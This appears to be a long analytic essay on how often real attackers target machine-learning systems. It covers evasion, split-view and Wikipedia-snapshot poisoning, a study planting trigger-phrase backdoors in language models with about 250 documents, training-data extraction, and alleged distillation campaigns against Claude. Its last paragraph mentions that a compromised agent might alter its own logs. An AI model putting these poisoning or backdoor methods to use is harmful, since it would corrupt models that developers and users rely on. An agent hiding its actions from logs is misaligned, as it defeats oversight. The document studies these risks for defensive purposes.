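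The fraud in China targeted a government tax facility that used face recognition to validate invoices for payment, according to Raff and colleagues, who cite the *Wall Street Journal*. The criminals obtained photographs of other people and used deepfakes to imitate the responses of a live person, so that the system took them for the people in the photographs. They then submitted invoices under the stolen identities and obtained about $77 million. The deepfakes served as a disguise, like the masks and wigs that people tried on ID.me, and nothing in this account suggests that anyone computed them against the tax office's model. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key, would have made the fraud much harder.

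Only one of these cases has a known loss, and it involved no optimised attack. This supports the claim that most companies can do without robust models for now. But the pattern partly reflects who reports attacks. Academics publish attacks because they are clever, and criminals don't publish theirs, so outsiders tend to learn of a crime only when the loss is too large to hide.

A good deal of evasion never makes the news, and few people would call it an incident. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners, one respondent said that users tried different comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had learned. Another described job seekers who sent many applications to find out what a recruitment system rewarded. Both groups were doing by hand roughly what a black-box attack does by algorithm. Neither respondent said how often it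 worked or what it cost. But a company with a public comment section very likely has adversaries of this kind, and even Raff and colleagues rate evasion by outsiders with limited knowledge as "realistic".

Such evidence can be uncertain. In the same survey, two respondents reported that image-recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but both doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately.

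### Poisoning

Raff and colleagues classify two of their eight cases as poisoning, but neither is convincing. One is the hat, whose wearer alters the input to a finished model, which is evasion. The other is the face-recognition service, where a badly configured web service left the training data and code open to anyone, but Raff and colleagues do not report any tampering. Without Tay, their list contains no actual poisoning by an attacker.

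The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoning, and Raff and colleagues call it that in their introduction. Microsoft withdrew Tay within about a day. The loss was mainly embarrassment, and nobody seems to have estimated its cost. Making Tay robust would have been far too expensive, and Raff and colleagues instead recommend having someone check the incoming data and review each new version before release. The case still shows that people try to corrupt models through their training data, since members of the public did so for fun and with no special knowledge.

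Any model that learns from what strangers send it, such as a mail filter that learns from a "not spam" button, has the same weakness. A list like Raff and colleagues', drawn from ATLAS and prominent papers, could easily miss attempts to mislead such a filter, because a mail provider that notices one can discard the false reports without telling anyone.

The most interesting case of poisoning in the survey by Grosse and colleagues came from inside the supply chain. One respondent wrote that a partner company's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models. The evidence is a single anonymous sentence, and only the sabotage would count as poisoning. Still, it describes attackers who had a motive and legitimate access and needed no technical skill.

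It also exposes a limit of the defence that Raff and colleagues favour against poisoning, which is to digitally sign each item of data together with its label. The signature shows whether anybody has changed the label since the labeller entered it, but a false label entered by the labeller also gets a valid signature. Raff and colleagues recognise this and recommend giving the same item to several labellers, which helps against one saboteur but would help less if a whole team feared for its jobs.

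Even the affected company can find it difficult to tell poisoning from an accident. Another respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one very common family of malware dominated the training data and made a new version of a detector worse than the previous one. The company traced the problem to a badly configured filter, but the first symptom would have been the same if someone had flooded the data on purpose.

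The term "poisoning" is also used too broadly. Bieringer and colleagues list search-engine poisoning and malicious software packages used in AI development among notable reports of attacks on real systems. A malicious package can do great damage to whoever installs it, but it poisons a model only if it tampers with the training data or labels. Otherwise it is an ordinary software attack on an AI developer.

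### How hard is it to poison a large model?

Raff and colleagues call poisoning "unrealistic" when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model, meaning that it is impractical in most cases and unlikely unless the company is negligent. They put its probability at roughly zero, which they say is their judgement about a typical company. They argue that thorough evaluations have often found poisoning ineffective, that a company can control who labels its data or return to an older version of it, and that an attacker who must alter a lot of data has better uses for his time.

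The first argument is weaker than it sounds because the study they cite for it covers only one special use of poisoning, as a defence against facial recognition. Returning to older data works for a model of something stable, but not for one that has to keep up with recent fraud. The last argument holds only if the attacker must alter a lot of data, and two sets of experiments address that condition directly.

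Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get bad data into a large training set, as earlier work had mostly assumed. Many big image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on one has to download the images again. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys an expired domain decides which image the next user receives. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different images.

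"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that in 2022, $1,000 spent on expired domains would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought 0.01%, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

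A purchased domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the data. To check this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. After filtering out search engines and other stray traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none of them, and their server answered every image request with "not found".

The researchers simulated the attack on their own computers to see whether so few images would matter. They replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the altered dataset. They left the captions unchanged because a real attacker could not edit them. The model then misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

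Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to poison text. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train many language models on periodic snapshots of the site. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep the edit even after a volunteer corrects the live page. Later researchers report the Carlini team's estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. That figure is an upper limit, because a campaign that large would be hard to miss.

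This study is also unusual because the researchers looked for real attackers. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In a dataset for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they found more than 175 million altered images. They examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious.

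This is evidence that nobody was using the method widely, and it is stronger evidence than the usual remark that no cases are known. But it covers only one route of attack and two datasets, the larger of which was only sampled, and it ends in August 2022. The researchers also admit that one of their checks, which compares how similar two images look, would miss an attacker whose new image looked enough like the old one.

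### A constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the usual assumption that an attacker needs to control some percentage of a language model's training text. One earlier study had used 0.1%. If the assumption were right, scale would be a defence, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

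The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

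With 250 documents the backdoor worked in models of every size, and with 100 it did not. A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so for a model with N parameters the poisoned share of the training text was

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × N).

The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack's success. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, the older figure, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

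The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the backdoor. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

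These results undercut the argument that an attacker must alter a great deal of data, but they don't establish that anyone could poison a commercial model. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also small by commercial standards, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might need more poisoned documents than one that produces nonsense.

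Both studies would fail parts of the test that Raff and colleagues apply. Researchers did the work without malice. A model that writes gibberish on command is of little use to most criminals, so "no gain" applies to the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. "Ordinary fix" applies to split-view poisoning. If the publisher of a dataset lists a cryptographic hash for each picture, a kind of fingerprint that changes if the picture does, the user's software can reject any substitute. (It will also reject pictures that someone has innocently resized.)

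Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the integrity checks they recommended. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still came without hashes. Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unlikely "absent negligence", but in this part of the field, at least, negligence was standard practice and continued after a public warning.

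Calling poisoning "unrealistic" is therefore more accurate for some companies than for others. It is fair for a firm that trains on its own clinical trials or machine readings, because an outsider would have to break in first. It is too strong for a developer that trains on the open web, where an attacker can insert poisoned data for as little as $60 and may not need more of it for a larger model. It is wrong for a company that retrains on public feedback, as the attack on Tay showed in 2016.

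Most companies, however, buy a model and perhaps fine-tune it, rather than crawling the web or training a large model themselves. They can do little about poisoned web pages, so it makes sense to leave that problem to the supplier. But they are responsible for their fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web. The experiments suggest that adding more clean examples would be a poor defence, so a company would do better to find out who writes its examples and have somebody else check them.

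## Have attackers extracted training data or copied models?

A company that trains a model on its own records has to worry about outsiders extracting data from the model as well as putting malicious data into it. Researchers have recovered training data from models many times, but documented cases of criminals doing so are very hard to find. There is a good deal of evidence that AI companies copy one another's models.

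### How a model leaks its training data

A model usually fits the records it was trained on slightly better than new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to tell whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses one patient with 99% confidence but is only about 80% confident for similar people it wasn't trained on. That patient was probably in the training data. But it is hard to know how much confidence is suspicious. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues addressed this by training imitation models on their own data. They knew which records each imitation was trained on, so they could learn how its outputs differed for those records and look for the same difference in the target. The method worked against models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

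In the best-known model inversion attack, from 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. The attack depended on each label belonging to one person. Inverting the label "cat" would produce a blurry average of many cats and reveal nothing private.

Kiribuchi and colleagues list some less familiar attacks related to these. In attribute inference, the attacker already has part of a record and uses the model to fill in a missing field. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of a bank's borrowers who default.

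Language models can also repeat parts of their training text word for word, and getting them to do so is called data extraction. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages of its training text. The further training OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

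### What would a criminal gain?

Raff and colleagues searched MITRE ATLAS and prominent papers for a real inversion attack by someone with partial knowledge of the model, and found none. None of their eight cases involves a criminal who recovered personal records by querying a model. The closest is the face-recognition service that exposed its training data, but the photographs were online, so an attacker could get them without inverting the model.

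Attackers gain more from ordinary data theft, which explains much of this. Membership inference tells them only whether a person's record was in the training data, and they must already have that record to run the attack. Stealing a database gives them every record in it at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how criminals and spies have used the company's Claude models, reports that intruders "typically move straight to databases and look for customer data". One group took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The same criminal network also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

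These cases show what a capable thief can get, but not how common such thefts are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and sees only intruders who use its own models. Anthropic also found individuals running campaigns alone that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If AI makes it easier to break into databases, querying a model for data becomes less attractive by comparison, even if that gets easier too.

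The argument assumes that the attacker can reach the database, but the model is sometimes much easier to reach. A hospital may guard its patient records well but license a model trained on them to a hundred clinics. If the training data came only from patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in it also learns that person's diagnosis. The likely attacker here is an employer or a former spouse who wants to know about one person, rather than a criminal who wants a million records to sell.

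Proprietary data can create the same problem. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a language model on its contracts and lets clients use it. A client who gets the model to repeat a clause from someone else's contract learns something that no stolen customer list would contain. Similarly, a rival bank might value the default rate in a lending model more than any borrower's name. These companies can't rely on the argument that databases are richer targets, because the attacker wants something that only the model exposes.

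### Differential privacy

The main defence against these attacks is differential privacy, which limits how far any one record can affect what an outsider sees. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a model or an answer, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

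This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the ε that measures changes to an image. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the data. With ε = 0.1, no result can raise the attacker's estimate above 52.5%. The limit is 73% with ε = 1 and over 99% with ε = 5. A supplier's promise of differential privacy therefore guarantees very little unless it states ε.

Engineers can add the necessary randomness during training, by capping each record's influence on the parameters and adding noise to every update. Outsiders can then query the model without limit and not weaken the guarantee. Raff and colleagues instead emphasise adding noise to the model's answers, which they call easy to do in a public interface. But each noisy answer still reveals a little about the training data. On the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10,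 which is almost no protection. A busy service would need much more noise or a strict limit on queries.

Noise that hides one patient also tends to hide any pattern that only a few patients show, so the model loses accuracy mainly on rare cases. Raff and colleagues suggest merging rare categories into a single "other", which makes individuals easier to hide. This would hardly affect a shop that forecasts demand, but a hospital that bought the model to spot a rare disease could no longer use it for that purpose.

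Raff and colleagues judge that the defence reduces accuracy only slightly and call inversion "solvable" for the average company, citing the defence's successful use by the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. Those projects mostly collected or published statistics about large numbers of people, which is easier than training an accurate model on a few thousand medical records. The defence therefore reduces accuracy least for companies with plenty of unremarkable data, which also need it least. A more modest measure, returning only a final answer such as "match" or "no match" without the confidence score, makes most of these attacks slower but not impossible.

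### Is it easier to build a model than to steal one?

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a competitor who copies a model wants its general ability. Raff and colleagues say differential privacy can only slow such copying. They are not very worried, because they think an attacker would usually find it easier to build their own model. Copying takes time and money, and the copy can at best equal the original, so the copier stays behind. They point out that Microsoft paid $1 billion for an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT, yet open-source developers reproduced much of its ability and released the result for free a year later.

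Raff and colleagues' other example is the machine-translation model that researchers copied by querying it. The copy covered one pair of languages, while commercial services cover more than 100 languages. Raff and colleagues calculate that copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times. This objection is fair if the thief wants to replace the whole service, but a company that only wants to translate English into Korean needs to run the attack just once.

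Copying makes financial sense when

Q + T + L < B,

where Q is the cost of the queries, T the cost of training the copy, L the expected cost of legal trouble and B the cost of building an equally good model independently. Raff and colleagues assume that B is usually modest. That is reasonable for most models, but the leading language models are far more expensive to develop, and their answers are for sale at a few cents each.

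### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

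Anthropic then accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, and told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories and attributing a much larger campaign to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026). The table gives the alleged number of exchanges, each a prompt and an answer.

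| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic made the accusation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, from April to June | June 2026 | Constantin |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 | ClawBeat |

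Adding the two figures for Alibaba could count some exchanges twice. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copier gained. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train an Alibaba model further. Given how few answers that project used, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be useful.

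The February campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic customer could easily match, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding that hundreds sent variations of the same prompt, aimed at the same narrow ability. Raff and colleagues similarly suggest flagging a translation customer who seems to live in France but never translates any French.

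According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that can do this still trails the original, but only by the time it takes to gather answers and train on them. It may not mind, because selling a less capable model at a much lower price can be a very good business. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distillers can't reproduce the full abilities of American models but can sell similar ones more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

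### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it is accusing its competitors and also uses its February post to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It bases its attributions on network addresses, payment patterns and account details that it says matched senior Moonshot staff and particular DeepSeek researchers. That would be strong evidence, but Anthropic describes it in the post without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check it.

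The US government has backed the accusations. In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

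The agencies got some details wrong. They say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. The mistake does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

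The Reuters investigation is a more useful check because it doesn't depend on the accusers. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Some researchers at Alibaba and other companies had published descriptions of training on answers from OpenAI's models. This makes it hard to doubt that the copying happens, though it does not confirm the alleged fraudulent accounts or the numbers in the table.

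Chinese replies have mostly disputed the American description of distillation. The commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the complaints an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In talks in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was standard practice, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

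They are right about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Breaking those terms is not the same as theft, though some of the alleged methods, such as paying with stolen credit cards, would be crimes whatever the purpose. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) observes that American developers build products on Chinese models too. But those models were released openly for others to build on, so the comparison is better evidence that the two countries' developers depend on each other than that they copy each other.

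It is less clear how much the copying matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role across China's AI sector. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, which is close to what Raff and colleagues predicted.

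### Which models are worth copying?

A rough calculation shows why the sceptics' argument fails for the leading developers. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000, which is small even beside the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training. The copier must still pay for chips and engineers, but gets someone else's research results for very little. Legal risk adds little to the expected cost while the copier is in another country. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill before the US House of Representatives that would authorise sanctions, and such a law could raise that cost.

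For most other companies, Raff and colleagues are still right. A retailer that fine-tunes a purchased model to sort customer complaints has little to fear from copying, since a rival can buy the same model and fine-tune it on its own complaints. The exception is a company that trains its model on expensive expert work and sells access to it. If a firm has paid radiologists to label 200,000 scans, a competitor with unlabelled scans might get most of the benefit of those labels by submitting its scans to the firm's model and keeping the answers.

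A copied model can also help an attacker evade the original, as happened with Proofpoint's spam filter. A bank's fraud model can therefore be worth copying even if it has no resale value. The bank should limit how much a stranger can learn from each refusal, though it doesn't need to make copying impossible.

The leading developers have hardly neglected copying. Anthropic has built systems to detect distillation, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other laboratories. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would also give worse answers to honest customers who were wrongly suspected. None of these measures involves a robust model. They haven't stopped the copying either, since the alleged Alibaba campaign from April to June began after Anthropic had announced its defences.

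## How often do attacks happen, and how many go unseen?

Recorded cases show that people do attack models, but a company deciding whether to pay for a defence needs to know how likely an attack is. That requires a base rate, which is the number of attacks in a given period divided by the number of systems at risk. Fifty burglaries a year is a low rate in a town of 100,000 houses but a high one in a town of 200. Incident collections such as MITRE ATLAS provide only a count of attacks. Nobody knows how many models were in use while ATLAS gathered its 57 case studies, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

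### Five attacks among 139 practitioners

The survey by Grosse and colleagues comes closest to measuring a rate for poisoning and evasion, because it also counted people who had seen no attack. The researchers asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI workflows, products or systems, and 24 (17.3%) said they had. They then asked those 24 to describe the most severe case. Nine descriptions were blank or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, and four concerned ordinary attacks, such as outsiders hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only five people (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning, of whom three reported evasion and two reported poisoning.

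Five may be an overcount, because two of the evasion reports were the errors in autonomous vehicles that respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Without them, the figure falls to 2.2%. The small numbers also make the estimate imprecise, and for 5 cases in 139 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 8%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure in 95% of repeated samples.) The calculation assumes a random sample, but these respondents chose to take part, so the real uncertainty is larger.

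The 3.6% is not an annual rate either, because the question had no time limit. If the respondents had worked with models for four years on average, the annual rate would be roughly 0.9%.

Other features of the survey make the figure too low. Eight people had experienced more than four circumventions but described only the worst, so they may have left out attacks on their models. A few respondents mentioned attacks only later in the questionnaire, including one whose users were testing the company's spam filters. The 139 also include people whose models no outsider could reach, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. If half were in that position, the rate among the rest would be about 7%. The survey therefore supports the modest claim that by 2022 a few per cent of practitioners had at some time recognised an attack on a model.

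### Why other surveys report far more

Companies that sell security or advice have published much higher figures. They include HiddenLayer (2024), which sells protection for AI models, the research firm Gartner (2025), and IBM, which reports each year on the cost of data breaches (IBM (2025) and IBM (2026)). Seals (2024), in *Survey*, describes a figure from HackerOne, which sells adversarial testing of AI systems. The table compares what each company counted.

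| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | An evasion or poisoning attack, at any time | 3.6% |
| HiddenLayer, first survey | 150 IT security and data science leaders | A breach of the company's AI in the past year | 77% |
| HackerOne, from Seals | 300 American IT and security professionals | An "AI-related security incident" in the last year | One third |
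| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | An attack through an AI application's prompt in the past 12 months | 32% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach of AI models or applications | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach of AI models or applications | Over 20% |

Much of the gap between 3.6% and 77% comes from what counts as a "breach". HiddenLayer's announcement does not define the term, but it lists supply-chain attacks that deliver ordinary malware among attacks on AI. In HiddenLayer's second survey, a year later, 45% of respondents traced breaches to malware in models from public repositories, and 33% traced them to chatbots. Such malware, like a malicious software package, attacks the computer rather than the model.

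The 77% may also include suspected breaches. The second survey found that 74% of organisations "definitely" knew of a breach in 2024, which HiddenLayer called a rise from 67% the year before. It probably used 67% rather than 77% because the other ten points came from people who thought a breach was likely but weren't sure.

The unit of counting matters just as much. HiddenLayer's respondents spoke for whole companies, which had an average of 1,689 models in production. If each model has a probability q of a breach in a year, independently of the others, a company with m models has at least one breach with probability

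1 − (1 − q)^m.

With m = 1,689, a q of only about 0.09%, or fewer than one model in a thousand, would produce the 77% result. Most companies could therefore report a breach in a year when almost none of their models had one. This is not an estimate of q, because real companies differ widely in size and their models share weaknesses.

IBM's percentages are lower partly because they measure something different. Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach, and the percentages are the share whose AI was involved. If 10% of all companies had such a breach in a year, a share of 21% would mean that about 2% of all companies had one involving AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) counts any attack on AI models or applications, and the attackers often got in through the surrounding systems. The most common causes in 2026 were compromised applications,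 plug-ins or programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). The year before, supply-chain compromise was the most common, at 30%, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

IBM's study is more useful for the trend because IBM measured the same thing two years running. Alston Privacy reports an increase from 13% to 21%, which is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. But companies also used more AI in the second year. If they had 60% more AI systems to attack, the risk per system may not have changed.

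IBM's report put the average cost of an incident at $5.33 million if it involved AI and $4.70 million if it didn't (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*). The most expensive attacks on AI were model inversion, at $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. This is some evidence that criminals use model inversion, which is otherwise hardly documented. However, an average cost doesn't show how many cases there were, and a victim could easily call any leak of training data model inversion. The figures also come from badly hit organisations, so a small firm that used IBM's average would greatly overestimate its expected loss.

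Gartner's 32% is the figure closest to adversarial machine learning, since prompt injection is an attack on the model. It suggests the rate from Grosse and colleagues is out of date for companies that run chatbots. But "experienced an attack" can include an attempt that failed, and Gartner's examples include getting a chatbot to produce biased output. The same survey found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack, usually meaning that someone used AI to deceive staff. IBM's headline finding, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", is also about the tools attackers used, not the systems they attacked.

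One recent figure has all three parts of a base rate. Gartner (2026) reports that 3% of enterprise applications built on generative AI had at least one major security incident in 2025, and that 9% had at least five minor ones. Its announcement doesn't define "major" or explain how incidents were counted, and the count includes mishaps in ordinary use, such as an AI tool disclosing data in the course of helping a user. If the figure is roughly right, attempted attacks on language-model applications are common, but serious harm is still unusual.

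### Accidents counted as attacks

Writers often count AI failures as attacks. An article in SC Media calls the entries in an AI incident database "thousands of examples of AI attacks", although the best-known such database covers failures of every sort. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites an earlier Gartner survey in which 41% of organisations reported an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by insiders and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11% of those surveyed experienced such an attack.

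An incident list can even contain entries in which nothing happened. *Gartner Warns of 40% Data Breaches from Cross-Border GenAI Misuse* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records a forecast as a "hazard". According to the automated explanation beside it, the source describes no specific breach. The monitor includes hazards deliberately, which is reasonable for a service that tracks emerging risks, but it means that the monitor's total can't be used as a count of attacks.

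This matters for the most recent academic assessment, by Pustozerova and colleagues in September 2026. They plot the OECD monitor's total alongside narrower counts of incidents that involve agents or security, and report that incidents are increasing. They also remark that documented attacks remain relatively few. Both can be true because the number of AI systems in use has grown too. If incidents double while the number of systems triples, the rate per system falls by a third.

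Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 to show that attackers rarely use optimised attacks. They did not make a new count, so their evidence is older than the paper's date suggests. The paper is still good evidence that 23 specialists saw no reason to abandon that view in 2026.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose a company watches 200 similar systems for a year and sees no attack. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be well above zero, since luck alone can produce a quiet year. If each system has a probability p of an attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^200. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p when it would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate still possible is the solution to

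(1 − p)^200 = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 1.5%. For n systems the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

This assumes that the company would notice every attack. If it would notice only a share d of them, the upper limit becomes about 3/(n × d), which is 15% for 200 systems and d = 10%. If it would notice only one attack in a hundred, the quiet year is almost no evidence that attacks are rare, because the company would have a 13% chance of noticing none even if all 200 systems had been attacked.

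The difference can decide whether a defence is worth buying. Suppose, as before, that an attack would cost a company £200,000 and the defence costs £10,000 a year. At a rate of 1.5%, the expected loss is £3,000 a year, which is less than the price of the defence. At 15%, it is £30,000, and the defence is well worth buying. Both rates are upper limits, so the 15% figure doesn't show that the company should buy the defence, but it does mean that a year in which the company saw no attacks isn't a good reason to decline it.

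A company can roughly estimate d by attacking its own systems. If an employee submits 20 altered invoices that fool the model, and the people monitoring it notice two, d is probably nearer 10% than 90%. Real attackers may be stealthier, but a rough estimate is still much better than the usual assumption that a company would surely know if it were attacked.

### Why attacks go unseen

Many attacks on models look like normal use. Someone who runs a membership inference attack, for example, sends the same kind of query as any customer and gets an ordinary answer. Bart Willemsen, an analyst at Gartner (2026), says that inference attacks "often evade conventional detection mechanisms". He was describing a wider group of attacks, in which AI works out private facts from apparently harmless data, but membership inference is hard to detect for the same reason. No file goes missing, so software that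 watches for stolen files has nothing to detect.

Even when an attack causes visible damage, its victims may take it for an ordinary model error. All models make errors, and a fraud that gets past a model because the criminal probed it looks the same in the records as one the model just missed. Some of the practitioners who answered Grosse and colleagues saw evasion this way. Six considered it relevant but not a security matter, and one suggested that it might be "a case of overfitting", in which a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new inputs. A team with that view would retrain the model and not look for an attacker.

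Some companies admit they can't tell. In IBM's 2025 study, 8% of breached organisations did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI. HiddenLayer (2026) asked 250 IT and security leaders about the previous 12 months, and 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach. Unlike the 77%, this finding casts doubt on any claim to know the true rate, whether high or low, but it still helps HiddenLayer, which sells detection.

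Agents could make the problem worse. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs, and that an attacker who knows how a company reports incidents can design an attack that the reports will miss. The text that misled an agent may also exist only while the agent is working, and so be gone before anyone investigates. Attackers can also introduce a compromise gradually, so that the company deletes its oldest logs before noticing anything. Experts raised these possibilities without observing how often they occur.

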